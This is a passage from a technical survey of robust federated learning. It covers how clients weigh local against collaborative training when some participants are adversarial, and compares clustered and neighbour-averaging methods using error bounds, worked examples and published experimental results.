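| No attackers | 0.74 |
| 150 attackers | 0.49 |
| 200 examples per client | 0.18 |
| Honest clients all alike | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation between honest clients of 4 | 0.33 |
| A client 6 units from the honest average | 0.22 |

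In this example, the best λ depends more on the amount of data than on the attackers. Making a quarter of the clients adversarial lowers it from 0.74 to 0.49, while having ten times as many examples lowers it from 0.59 to 0.18. When honest clients are identical, the best λ is 1/(1 + κ), so a client should keep some weight on its own data, however noisy that data is.

The factor of 3 makes the bound loose. When the client trains alone (λ = 0), the true expected error is 11.25, but the bound gives 33.75. At λ = 0.59 the bound gives 13.8, which is more than the true error of training alone, so it does not prove that collaboration helps. A tighter calculation proves that it does at λ = 0.59. The client's noise and bias together produce a root-mean-square error of 1.81, and the attackers can add at most 1.15, so the expected squared error is at most 2.96², or about 8.8. With full collaboration,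 the same calculation allows an error of up to 15.7, which is worse than training alone.

The choice of κ is also optimistic. The simulations used nearest-neighbor mixing followed by a trimmed mean, and the general bound for mixing gives this combination a coefficient of at least 2 in this setting. With κ = 2, the best λ would be about 0.25 instead of 0.59.

The simulations nevertheless agree fairly well with the smaller κ. Allouah and colleagues had the attackers flip signs, averaged the errors over 20 runs, and varied the differences between honest clients, the number of attackers and the noise. The λ with the lowest measured error followed the same trends as the formula. With 150 attackers, the best λ halved the error of the local estimate, close to the 49% reduction the formula predicts. But sign flipping is only one attack, and κ has to account for the worst one, so a client that expects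 a more damaging attack has reason to choose a lower λ.

### Unusual honest clients

The last row of the table describes an honest client three standard deviations from the average. It should put 78% of the weight on its own estimate, and collaboration lowers its error bound by only 22%. If it used the typical client's λ of 0.59, its expected squared error would be about 14.4, compared with 11.25 from training alone, even if the aggregate matched the honest average exactly.

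With its own λ, such a client at least avoids a shared model that suits other clients. But it gets little from the federation, because most of the data come from clients unlike it.

A client may be unable to tell from its own examples whether it is unusual. The average of 20 examples has a standard error of about 3.4, larger than the standard deviation of 2 between honest clients' true means. If those true means are normally distributed, clients whose sample averages are 6 units from the honest average have true means only about 1.6 units from it, on average. A client that set λ from its apparent distance would often withdraw from a collaboration that would have helped it.

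*Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi, 2025) gives each client more information for deciding how much to rely on the others. Honest clients belong to k equally common groups, and each client has one observation of its group's mean, with variance 1. The server discards isolated observations, clusters the rest and computes each cluster's median. It also compares the number of observations near each cluster with the number expected from honest clients, and treats any surplus as a sign of attackers. Each client receives the medians and estimates of their quality based on this comparison. It gives the nearest median a weight of 1/(1 + g²), where g² bounds that median's squared error, and relies on its own observation if no median is close.

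This scheme lowers λ mainly where the attackers are, whereas the κ in the earlier formula lowers it for every client. Let r be the ratio of adversarial to honest clients. Managoli and colleagues proved that no method can bring the average honest client's squared error below about 0.2r, and that their own method's error is roughly r when the groups are far apart. With one attacker for every ten honest clients, the error is then between about 0.02 and 0.1, compared with 1 for a client working alone.

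Individual clients can do much better or worse than the average. The attackers' best strategy is to concentrate on a few groups, whose members then gain almost nothing from collaborating while everyone else gets a nearly perfect estimate. This can happen even when attackers are a small share of all clients, because they may still outnumber the group they target. The guarantee also requires group means at least 13.5 standard deviations apart, and it assumes that attackers know those means but cannot see the honest clients' observations.

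### The theorem for classification

The second theorem of Allouah and colleagues covers binary classifiers. It bounds a client's excess risk, which is how much higher its model's expected loss on new data from its own distribution is than the lowest achievable loss. After enough rounds, and with high probability, the excess risk is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{5L}{\mu^2}\,\lambda^2\kappa G^2}_{\text{attack}}+\underbrace{2\lambda\,\Phi_i}_{\text{discrepancy}}+\underbrace{\frac{4q}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\left(1-\lambda+\tfrac{\lambda}{n-f}\right)^2+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{n-f}}}_{\text{sample size}} .$$

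The constants L and μ describe the greatest and least curvature of the loss. The attack term is the error that remains when using the robust gradient, and it has the same factor λ²κG² as a single step of the algorithm.

Φᵢ measures how much client i's data differ from the honest clients' average. For every model the client could choose, it bounds the gap between the model's expected loss on the client's distribution and its expected loss on that average. This measure is conservative, since a single model with a large gap can make Φᵢ large even if training would never produce that model.

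The last term accounts for overfitting to a limited sample. The factor q grows roughly with the square root of P, the pseudo-dimension of the set of possible models, which measures the set's complexity. The term is 4q/√m at λ = 0 and smaller by a factor of about √(n − f) at λ = 1, which is a factor of ten with 100 honest clients.

Minimizing a simplified version of the bound, without constants and logarithms and with many clients, gives

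$$\lambda^*\approx\frac{\sqrt{P/m}-\Phi_i}{\frac{f}{n}\,G^2},$$

with values below 0 rounded up to 0 and values above 1 rounded down to 1. If Φᵢ exceeds √(P/m), the client should train alone. Suppose P is 50 and Φᵢ is 0.2. A client with 200 examples has √(P/m) = 0.5 and should collaborate, while one with 5,000 examples has √(P/m) = 0.1 and should not. The switch comes at 1,250 examples. Because the formula leaves out constants, these numbers show only how the threshold moves.

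The attackers' share appears only in the denominator, so doubling it halves λ when λ is between 0 and 1 but never moves the threshold. The threshold stays fixed because the attack term grows with λ² and is negligible when λ is small, whereas the discrepancy and the gain from a larger sample both change in proportion to λ. In this approximation, heterogeneity determines whether a client should collaborate at all, and attackers limit how much. In mean estimation, the difference between clients also enters through λ², so the best λ can become very small but never reaches zero.

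The theorem requires every honest client's loss to be smooth and strongly convex, and the spread of honest gradients to stay below G² at every allowed setting of the parameters. The parameters must lie in a bounded region with the minimum in its interior, and the loss must stay between 0 and 1. Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition. Both formulas for λ\* minimize an upper bound on the error, so the λ they give may not have the lowest actual error.

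In *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, Ye, Sun and Ling (2025) give seemingly opposite advice. When there are attackers, they recommend cooperation if honest clients' data differ greatly and each client has few examples, but call it unnecessary if the data are alike. In their experiment, 2 of 10 participants were adversarial and the honest ones held very different mixes of handwritten digits. A participant that trained alone had a much larger gap between training and test loss than those that cooperated.

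The two groups disagree because they score models on different distributions. Ye and colleagues use the average of all honest clients' distributions. A client that has seen mostly 3s and 7s then has to recognize all ten digits, so the discrepancy between its data and everyone's hurts it if it trains alone. Allouah and colleagues score the model on the client's own distribution, where the same discrepancy hurts the client if it cooperates. Which advice applies depends on whether the client's future data will look like its past data or like everyone else's.

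Their advice about identical data also assumes that the number of examples grows without limit. With 20 noisy examples each, identical clients in the simulation above should still set λ to 0.8.

### Experiments on Phishing and MNIST

Allouah and colleagues tested the theory with 20 clients on two tasks. They trained logistic regression on the Phishing detection dataset and a small convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Clients held different proportions of the classes, and each client's test data matched the proportions in its training data. Up to 9 of the 20 clients flipped signs. The honest clients combined gradients with nearest-neighbor mixing and a trimmed mean, a leading defense for clients whose data differ. Each result is an average over five runs.

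With 9 attackers, robust federated learning (λ = 1) left honest clients with less than 50% accuracy on the two-class Phishing task, which is no better than guessing. Most clients were still honest, as the theory of robust rules requires, but the theory's guarantee is weak when the majority is this small. With n = 20 and f = 9, no rule can have a κ below 9/2 = 4.5, so the permitted squared error is at least 4.5 times the honest spread. Lowering λ recovered much of the lost accuracy.

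With 3 or 6 attackers and little data per client, an intermediate λ gave higher accuracy on MNIST than either extreme. An intermediate λ also beat both extremes on Phishing with 3 attackers. Full collaboration was not the best choice when there were many attackers, when honest clients differed strongly, or when each client had plenty of data.

Allouah and colleagues also used the Phishing dataset to compare robust federated learning with training alone, without mixing the two. When each client had more examples, training alone became the better option at a smaller share of attackers. This agrees with both formulas, in which more data favor a lower λ. The MNIST results are more informative for practice because the predicted pattern appeared even though the network violates the theorem's convexity assumption.

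These experiments used the same λ for all clients, so they did not test the prediction that unusual clients should collaborate less. They also compared the values of λ by test accuracy after training, which shows that a good λ existed but not that a client could have found it.

### Choosing λ in practice, and later extensions

To use the formulas directly, a client would need to know its distance from the honest average, the variation among honest clients and the number of attackers to expect. Methods for federations without attackers avoid this by learning λ from data. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) has each client train a local and a federated model, mix them at several values of λ, and keep the mixture that does best on held-out examples. Since the candidates include 0 and 1, the chosen mixture is at least as good as either model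 on those examples. But the client loses a fifth of its training data, and a client with 20 examples would choose λ using only four, which makes the choice close to arbitrary.

*Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging* (2026) applies the same kind of mixing to language models. Each client has two adapters (small sets of added parameters), one it trained alone and one from federated training. On commonsense reasoning tasks, mixing them with an intermediate λ beat using either adapter alone for nearly all clients. The best λ rose as the federated adapter received more training, and so did the method's estimates of λ, which it computes from the data. Intermediate collaboration is therefore useful in much larger models than those of Allouah and colleagues, although none of these clients were adversarial. Adversaries, if present, can also try to corrupt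 the information a client uses to estimate λ.

*Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction* (2025) makes the withdrawal automatic, again in a setting without attackers. Its error is that of learning alone multiplied by the larger of two numbers: 1/n, where n is the number of clients, and a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the clients' objectives differ. With 100 clients, the error can be 100 times smaller than learning alone if their objectives match, five times smaller if the measure is 0.2, and no smaller if it is 1.

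Other work from 2025 and 2026 does consider adversarial clients. In a system where clients send one bit per parameter, Lan and colleagues found that weakening the penalty that ties personal models to the global one, which is the same as lowering λ, offsets some of the harm from heterogeneity. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026) proves that broad families of such penalty methods can be fundamentally suboptimal once some participants are adversarial, so even with a perfectly chosen penalty they may be less accurate than another method. Allouah and colleagues likewise noted that their mixture of a local estimate and a robust aggregate need not be the best estimator.

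The degree of collaboration can instead vary within the model. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) assumes that honest clients start from a common base model and adapt it only along a few shared directions, each by its own amount, so their models should agree in every other direction. The server takes the difference between each pair of clients' models, which cancels the unknown base, and uses these differences to find the shared directions and identify clients that do not fit the pattern. Each accepted client keeps its own values along the shared directions and takes the average of all accepted clients in the other directions. In the terms used above, λ is 0 in some directions and 1 in the others.

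He and colleagues proved that this beats local training when the benefit of averaging outweighs the harm from errors in finding the shared directions and from honest clients' departures from them. They tested the method by fine-tuning a small Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to copy text. The method detected the contaminated client and gave the others better accuracy than either local fine-tuning or plain averaging. A copying task with one contaminated client is a mild test, and the method depends on honest clients sharing the structure it looks for.

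The interpolated objective makes no such assumption, but it also ignores any structure that exists, because it gives all other honest clients equal weight. The client 6 units from the average might have 50 others close to it. Their data would be far more useful to it than data from the remaining 450 honest clients, but no value of λ lets it favor those 50.

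## Training one model per group of similar clients

With clustered federated learning, the client 6 units from the average would share a model with the 50 clients close to it and ignore the other 450. *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning* (Vo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as dividing clients with different data into groups of similar clients, so that techniques designed for similar data work again.

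Robust aggregation is one such technique, because its error shrinks as the honest updates become more alike. In the earlier example of 50 clients sending −1 and 50 sending +1, a single attacker could move the median a full unit. If each half trains its own model, the two medians stay at −1 and +1 whatever number the attacker sends to either group.

Real clients in a group differ at least by sampling noise. Suppose that 51 clients have the same true mean and that each estimates it from 20 examples with a variance of 225, as in the earlier simulations. Five attackers then join the group, and the server uses a rule with the lowest possible κ, 5/46. The group's estimate has an expected squared error of at most about 2.4, compared with 11.25 for a client training alone. The group's error approaches zero as the number of examples per client grows, because the honest members differ only by sampling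 noise.

However, attackers can more easily outnumber honest clients in a small group. If all 100 attackers in a federation of 600 joined this group, they would outnumber its honest members almost two to one. The server also has to find the groups using only what clients send.

### Grouping clients and filtering out suspects

Many defenses cluster updates for a different purpose: they discard the clusters that look malicious and train a single model on the rest.

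In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) give the server a trusted dataset. In every round, the server measures the loss of each client's model on this dataset, divides the models into a low-loss and a high-loss cluster, and averages only those in the low-loss cluster. In their experiments, 5 of 10 clients attacked from the 15th round on. When the attackers trained on false labels, the method reached 98.4% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 49.8% for multi-Krum and 36.7% for plain averaging.

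All the clients in these experiments held similar data. As with FLTrust, the method could fail honest clients whose kind of data the server's dataset does not cover. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on a few clients known to be honest. The server looks for a dense cluster of honest updates, then clusters again to recover honest updates that at first looked like outliers. This retains more of the unusual honest clients, but they still share one model with everyone else.

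The server can group clients without deciding who is honest. Attackers whose updates resemble nobody else's form their own group and train a model that only they receive. Honest clients with rare data are also grouped separately, and they get a model that suits them. In the earlier example of the dialect speakers, the two speakers and the two attackers who imitate them would form a group, and its update would be 1, which is right for the speakers. But the speakers are not a majority of the group, so it is safe only while the attackers keep imitating them.

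### Splitting clients by the direction of their updates

Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, first train a single model for everyone and then check whether it suits everyone. Suppose the clients come from two groups that hold fractions a₁ and a₂ of the data, and let g₁ and g₂ be the groups' gradients. Once the single model has converged, the average gradient is zero:

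$$a_1g_1+a_2g_2=0 .$$

Either both gradients are zero and the model fits both groups, or the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The server can detect opposition from the cosine similarity of two clients' updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The procedure has four steps:

1. The clients train one model by federated averaging until the average update is close to zero.
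2. If every client's own update is also close to zero, the procedure stops, because one model fits them all.
3. Otherwise, the server divides the clients into two groups, choosing the division that makes the highest similarity between clients on opposite sides as low as possible.
4. If the division is clear enough for the expected amount of sampling noise, each group repeats the procedure, starting from the model trained so far.

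Sattler and colleagues proved a condition under which a split is certain to be right. Let γ be the largest ratio, among all clients, of the sampling error in a client's gradient to the length of its group's true gradient. Two clients with the same data distribution then have a similarity of at least 1 − 2γ². With two groups, the best division keeps the similarity between clients on opposite sides at or below −(1 − 2γ²). The server therefore never separates clients that belong together if γ is below about 0.71. With more groups, the guarantee requires a smaller γ, but in simulations with random gradients the split was almost always right even with more than ten groups and γ above 1.

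The experiments used 20 clients in four groups, and each group swapped a different pair of labels, such as 1 and 7. On handwritten digits, 20 examples per client were enough for a correct first split, while CIFAR-10 images required about 500. With somewhat more data, about ten rounds of training were enough, well before the model had converged.

The procedure can keep clients with very different data in the same group if one model fits them all. In another test, one client held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. A single model can recognize all ten digits, so both clients' updates shrank toward zero and the server had no reason to split them. Such a group comes close to the exception described earlier, in which one set of parameters fits every honest client, so robust aggregation can work late in training.

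In *On the Byzantine Robustness of Clustered Federated Learning* (2020), Sattler, Müller, Wiegand and Samek treated attackers as another source of incompatible updates. They applied the method to clients that behaved unpredictably or tried to disrupt training. According to the *Federated Learning* page of Fraunhofer HHI, where Sattler and Samek did this work, the method reliably detected these clients and removed them from training by placing them in separate groups. The evidence was experimental, with no proof of robustness.

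Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) later tested the same idea as a filter in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, with less favorable results. In every round, the server divided the updates into two clusters by cosine similarity and averaged only the larger one. Five of the 20 clients attacked. On handwritten digits, sign flipping reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing, whether or not honest clients held similar data. Plain averaging did about as badly, so the filter gave no protection.

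Cosine similarity does not depend on an update's length, so an attacker can pass the filter with an update that is far too long. When Li, Ngai and Voigt clipped the updates first, accuracy under the same attack rose to 97.8% with similar data and 93.8% with differing data. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy with clipping was 78.0% with similar data and only 24.3% with differing data.

These results do not carry over directly to recursive splitting, which waits for training to converge before it splits clients and gives every group a model. But waiting is risky because the server averages everyone's updates until the first split, and attackers who keep sending large updates can prevent the convergence that triggers the split.

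### Letting each client choose its group

The Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm, or IFCA, leaves the sorting to the clients. Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, have the server keep k models, one per group, with k fixed in advance. In each round:

1. The server sends all k models to a random subset of clients.
2. Each client computes the loss of every model on its own data and picks the model with the lowest loss.
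3. The client trains that model and returns the result, together with its choice.
4. For each group, the server averages the models from the clients that picked it.

A client can change groups in any round, so it can correct an early mistake. Attackers cannot alter the data an honest client uses to choose its group, but they can damage the models it chooses from.

How well this works depends on the separation Δ, which Ghosh and colleagues measure as the smallest distance between the best parameters of two groups. For linear regression, they proved that if every model starts within Δ/4 of its group's best parameters, each round halves the remaining distance until the error reaches a floor of order

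$$\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}}+e^{-cm}.$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, δ is the smallest group's share of the clients, d is the number of parameters, and c is larger when the groups are farther apart relative to the noise. Apart from its dependence on δ and a logarithm, the first term matches the best possible error even for a server that knows each client's group. The second term comes from clients that choose the wrong group and shrinks very quickly as clients gather data. For other strongly convex losses, it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/m.

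Ghosh and colleagues tested IFCA with neural networks on rotated images, so that clients fell into clear groups. They used four angles for the digits and two for CIFAR-10. None of the clients attacked. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Data | Clients | Examples per client | IFCA | Global model | Local-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 4,800 | 50 | 94.2 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
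| Rotated digits | 1,200 | 200 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 80.1 |
| Rotated CIFAR-10 | 200 | 500 | 81.5 | 77.9 | 34.0 |

The advantage over training alone was largest when clients had too little data to train a good model themselves. Real clients may not form such clear groups. On FEMNIST, an algorithm similar to IFCA beat a single global model, but several other methods beat both. Ghosh and colleagues suggested that FEMNIST's writers may not fall into clear groups and recommended choosing a method that fits the data.

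### Two failures that need no attacker

Both methods can fail even when every client is honest. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of each failure.

IFCA can get stuck with two clients sharing one model when each should have its own. Suppose the clients have the losses (x + 0.5)² and (x − 0.5)², which are lowest at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, and the two models start at x = −1.5 and x = 0. The first client's loss is 1 at −1.5 and 0.25 at 0, and the second client's is 4 and 0.25, so both choose the model at 0. Their gradients there are +1 and −1, which average to zero, so that model does not move. The other model does not move either, because neither client chose it. Every later round is the same. Taking several local steps before averaging does not help, because the clients move equally far in opposite directions.

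The convergence theorem does not cover these starting values. The separation is 1, so each model would have to start within 0.25 of its client's best value, but these models start 1 and 0.5 away. Models that started at −0.4 and 0.1 would separate the clients immediately, even though 0.1 is also too far from its client's best value for the theorem to apply.

A natural remedy is therefore to try several starts. In their linear-regression simulations, Ghosh and colleagues used ten random starts and counted a trial as successful if at least one run came close to the true parameters. A real server does not know those parameters. It could compare the runs by the losses that clients report, but attackers can report false losses.

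Recursive splitting handles this example easily. The single model converges to x = 0, where the two gradients point in opposite directions, so the server separates the clients.

It fails on a different example with three clients. Client 1 has gradient x, and client 2 has gradient x − 1/2. Client 3 has a noisy gradient that equals x or x − 1 with equal probability. Its average is x − 1/2, so clients 2 and 3 belong together and client 1 belongs alone.

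The expected average of the three gradients is zero at x = 1/3. At that point client 1 sends 1/3 and client 2 sends −1/6, while client 3 sends 1/3 half the time and −2/3 otherwise. When client 3 sends 1/3, its update points the same way as client 1's, so the server groups clients 1 and 3 and leaves client 2 alone. (Werner and colleagues work the example at x = 1/4 and draw the groups differently, but their split also parts clients 2 and 3.)

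The procedure only divides groups and never merges them, so it cannot put clients 2 and 3 back together. If a later split also separates clients 1 and 3, all three end up training alone. The check for sampling noise does not catch the mistake. Client 3's sampling error is three times as large as its true gradient, but the updates on the two sides point in exactly opposite directions, which appears to the server to be the clearest possible split. Sattler and colleagues note that the server can return to the earlier model if accuracy drops after a split, but this only restores the single model and does not recover the right groups.

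Werner and colleagues' own algorithm avoids permanent mistakes of this kind by comparing the clients' gradients afresh in every round.

### Robust aggregation inside the groups

IFCA averages the updates within each group, so a single attacker can move a group's model anywhere. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (Tao, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023) replaces this average with the median or trimmed mean of each coordinate. In the paper's threat model, attackers can claim to belong to any group and send any update.

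Their proof assumes that losses are strongly convex and that each model starts within Δ/4 of its group's best parameters, or closer if the loss curves more in some directions than in others. Clients also need enough data to recognize their group. The required number of examples grows as 1/Δ⁴, so halving the distance between groups multiplies that number by 16.

The limit on attackers is strict because all of them might join the smallest group, where the proof guarantees only that at least a quarter of the honest members choose the right model in a given round. If β is the attackers' share of all clients and δ is the smallest group's share, there may be up to 4β/δ attackers for every honest member who chose correctly. The server has to trim at least this fraction of the updates from each end, but less than half, so β must be below δ/8. With ten equal groups, the guarantee holds only if attackers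 make up no more than about 1% of clients. Honest clients who choose the wrong group count toward the same limit.

Under these conditions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the trimmed mean brings each group's parameters to within

$$\frac{\beta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{d}{\sqrt m}+\frac{d}{\sqrt{\delta nm}}$$

of their best values. The first term is the attackers' effect, and it depends on how numerous they are relative to the smallest group. The second is the error from the group's limited pool of data. Both terms vanish as clients gather more examples, which is what grouping is supposed to achieve and what a single robust model cannot.

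The bound is weak for large models because d multiplies both terms. In linear regression, a client that trains alone has an error of about √(d/m), again ignoring constants. With 500 parameters and one attacker for every ten members of the smallest group, the first term is already about twice that, so the bound does not show that collaborating is better than training alone. Tao and colleagues name the dependence on d and the strict requirement on the starting point as the main limitations of their method.

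The tests used simulated linear regression with 2 to 15 groups of about 40 clients, 100 examples per client and up to 500 parameters. The attackers, 5% of all clients, drew their data from regressions with much larger coefficients and also distorted their gradients. Both robust versions generally had lower errors than plain IFCA, and all methods did worse as the number of groups grew.

Tao and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one by Ghosh and others (2019), in which every client trains alone, the server clusters the resulting models once, and each group trains with a robust rule. This earlier method was the most accurate with 20 or 50 parameters but the least accurate in larger problems, where clustering became unreliable. The earlier method cannot correct a wrong assignment, whereas IFCA lets clients choose their group again in every round.

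The simulated attackers were much milder than those in the theorem. They chose groups by lowest loss, as honest clients do, instead of all joining the smallest one. The server trimmed only 5% of the updates from each end. The theorem requires trimming about 42% with two groups, and no amount of trimming satisfies it with five or more. The experiments therefore suggest that the method can work beyond its proven limits, but only against attackers who do not coordinate.

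### Work from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Vo and colleagues wrote that the robustness of clustered methods was still largely unstudied and that existing defenses did not protect them adequately. Work since then has mostly strengthened individual parts of the approach.

*Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) improves IFCA by adding a step in which the server forms initial groups from a matrix of similarities between clients, instead of relying on random starting models. The server still takes a plain average within each group, so the change does nothing to stop an attacker who joins a group.

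Privacy is another difficulty, because clients may not want to reveal which group they belong to. *EBS-CFL* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents a clustered method for such clients that also defends against poisoning. The server discards negatively correlated gradients and weights the positively correlated ones, without seeing any individual client's gradient. It also checks that clients have encoded their gradients correctly. Each client's communication is of order kℓ + k² and its computation is of order k²ℓ, where k is the number of groups and ℓ is the size of a gradient, so both grow with the number of groups. Correlation is a more reasonable test inside a group of similar clients than across a whole federation, but it can miss attackers whose updates point roughly the same way as honest ones.

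*Robust Federated Clustering under Heterogeneity and Adversaries* (Bravo and Dalleiger, 2026) presents a way to protect the clustering step. Clients add noise to what they send, which gives them differential privacy (a formal limit on what others can learn about their data), and the server combines the results with a robust rule. The algorithm has theoretical robustness guarantees, and in experiments on synthetic and real data it found good clusters within a few rounds, including in cases where earlier methods failed. The guarantees do not cover the further step of training a separate model for each group of clients.

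The scheme of Managoli and colleagues, described earlier, has the most complete theory of these recent methods, but it estimates averages instead of training models and works only when the groups are far apart. When groups overlap, a client may have useful neighbors in more than one group, but a method that assigns each client to a single group lets it use only the neighbors in that group.

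## Giving each client its own average of the others' updates

If each client forms its own average, it can use updates from neighbors that clustering would put in different groups, and nobody has to decide how many groups there are or where each one ends. Suppose the ideal updates of eleven clients lie at the whole numbers from 0 to 10. Any way of dividing this line into groups separates some clients from their nearest neighbors. If each client instead averages the updates within 2 units of its own, the client at 5 uses those from 3 to 7, and the client at 6 uses those from 4 to 8.

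When a client's average uses updates chosen for their similarity to its own, an attacker can gain influence over that client by submitting a similar update. As with groups, attackers who imitate the dialect speakers in the earlier example would still be included in those speakers' averages.

### Averaging only nearby gradients

Werner and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm named Federated-Clustering. Every client keeps a personal model, and each round has four steps:

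1. Each client sends its model to all the others.
2. Every other client computes the gradient of its own loss at that model and returns it.
3. The client combines the gradients it receives with its own, using a procedure that limits the effect of distant ones.
4. It updates its model with the result.

Each client compares gradients that are all computed at its own model. This matters because gradients shrink to zero as training converges. Suppose two clients have their best parameters at 0 and 2. If each reported the gradient at its own finished model, both would send 0 and look identical. But at the first client's model, the second client's gradient is still large. Comparing gradients at the same model also resolves the earlier example in which IFCA gets stuck. The two clients' gradients at the shared model are +1 and −1, so any radius below 2 keeps them apart.

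The combining procedure, Threshold-Clustering, starts with the client's own gradient as the center v and then makes several passes over the n gradients z₁, …, zₙ. In each pass, gradients within a radius τ of the center keep their values, and the client replaces every gradient outside the radius with the center itself. The average of all n values becomes the new center:

$$v_{\text{new}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\begin{cases}z_j & \text{if } \|z_j-v\|\le\tau,\\ v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

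Suppose the gradients are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, the client's own is 0, and the radius is 3. In the first pass the client keeps 0, 1 and 2, replaces the other three with 0, and gets an average of 0.5. The next two passes give 0.75 and 0.875, and the center approaches 1, the average of the three nearby gradients. Each pass halves the remaining distance because half the clients are inside the radius. If only a tenth were inside, each pass would cover a tenth of the remaining distance, so the center moves slowly away from the client's own gradient when the client has few neighbors.

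If the client that sent 12 were an attacker and sent 1,000 instead, nothing would change.

### The error bound and attackers at the edge of the radius

Werner and colleagues proved a bound on the error of this procedure. They assume that clients fall into groups, that members of a group draw their gradients from the same distribution with variance at most σ², and that the average gradients of different groups are at least Δ apart. The algorithm itself needs no list of groups, but the proof assumes that groups exist. After enough passes, and leaving out constants, the expected squared distance between a client's center and the true average of its group is at most

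$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta n}+\frac{\sigma^3}{\Delta}+\beta\sigma\Delta ,$$

where δ is the group's share of all clients, so that δn is its size, and β is the attackers' share. The separation Δ must be at least of order σ/δ, β must be at most of order δ, and the client sets the radius to about √(δσΔ).

The term σ²/(δn) is the error the client would have if it knew which clients were in its group and averaged their gradients. The term σ³/Δ is the extra error from not knowing this. Noise pushes some members of the group outside the radius and brings some clients from other groups inside, and both happen less often when the groups are far apart. Some extra error is unavoidable, because even without attackers, no method can guarantee an error below the order of σ⁴/Δ² + σ²/(δn).

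The last term, βσΔ, comes from attackers whose values are close enough for the client to keep. In the example above, if an attacker sends the value 3, it falls exactly on the radius in the first pass, so the client keeps it. The center then approaches 1.5, the average of 0, 1, 2 and 3, instead of 1.

More generally, an attacker's gradient can pull on the center only from within the radius, so each attacker pulls from a distance of at most τ. Attackers have weight β in the average, and the honest members of the group pull back with weight δ. The two pulls balance when the center is at most (β/δ)τ from the group's average. With τ² = δσΔ, the squared error is at most

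$$\left(\frac{\beta}{\delta}\right)^2\delta\sigma\Delta=\frac{\beta}{\delta}\cdot\beta\sigma\Delta ,$$

which is no more than βσΔ as long as attackers do not outnumber the group.

Increasing the separation Δ therefore shrinks one of the two terms that contain it, because the groups become easier to tell apart. It increases the other, because the recommended radius grows with Δ and leaves attackers more room. The table gives the bound, with constants dropped, for σ = 1 and a group of 75 among 300 clients (δ = 0.25).

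| Separation Δ | No attackers | 1% attackers | 5% attackers | 10% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 1.68 |

The client's own gradient has a variance of 1, so a bound above 1 does not show that using the others' gradients helps. With a separation of 8, the bound passes 1 when attackers make up about 11% of clients, or 33 of the 300. Because Δ must be at least about σ/δ, the attack term is always at least about (β/δ)σ², so the bound can fall below the client's own variance only if the honest members of its group outnumber the attackers.

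These numbers show how the bound behaves more than how large the error is. The constants are not small. One of them comes from adding up the errors of successive passes and can reach 2/δ, which is 8 here. But with 5% attackers and Δ = 8, the balance of pulls gives an attack error of only 0.08, while the theorem's bound is 0.4.

The radius doesn't always have to grow with the separation, either. The theorem assumes only that the noise has bounded variance, so a group may contain honest gradients far from its average, and a wide radius avoids cutting these off. A client whose noise produces few such outliers could use a smaller radius, which would leave attackers less room to shift its average. On CIFAR-10 images without attackers, Werner and colleagues found that a tighter radius reduced accuracy only slightly.

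Over a training run of T rounds, the average squared gradient of a client's loss is at most of order √(E/T), where E is the three-term bound. This goes to zero even with attackers present, whereas a single robust model keeps an error of order κ times the differences between honest clients. The improvement comes from the assumption that all members of a group share the same best parameters, so their gradients agree more closely as each client uses larger batches of examples.

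Those batches have to grow in proportion to T, so a client with m examples has enough data for only about √(m/E) rounds. The guaranteed error therefore falls as 1/m^(1/4), more slowly than the error of a client that trains alone, which falls as 1/√m by the same measure. So the theorem does not show that collaborating under attack is worthwhile for clients with plenty of data.

### A test with conspicuous attackers

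Werner and colleagues first tested the algorithm without attackers on handwritten digits, with 300 clients in four equal groups. In one task each group had the digits rotated to a different angle, and in the other each group used different labels for the same digits. Federated-Clustering reached 75.4% and 77.0% accuracy, a few points above local-only training but well below the 84.7% and 85.1% of a method that was given the true groups.

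Part of this gap probably arises because the experiment, to save computation, split the clients at random into 16 subsets in every round. Each client therefore compared itself with about 18 others, of whom only four or five belonged to its group. Each client also used a radius that contained the nearest 20% of gradients, instead of the theorem's radius, which requires knowing δ, σ and Δ. This rule admits the same number of clients however far away they are, so a client with fewer similar peers would include gradients from dissimilar clients.

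The task with different labels already resembles label poisoning, because from any one client's point of view, three quarters of the others train on wrong labels. A single model trained by plain averaging reached only 22.2%.

For the test with adversarial clients, Werner and colleagues kept the four sets of labels and placed 50 honest and 50 malicious clients in each group. The malicious clients sent either very large gradients or gradients with reversed signs. Plain averaging performed poorly under both attacks, while Federated-Clustering still reached high accuracy.

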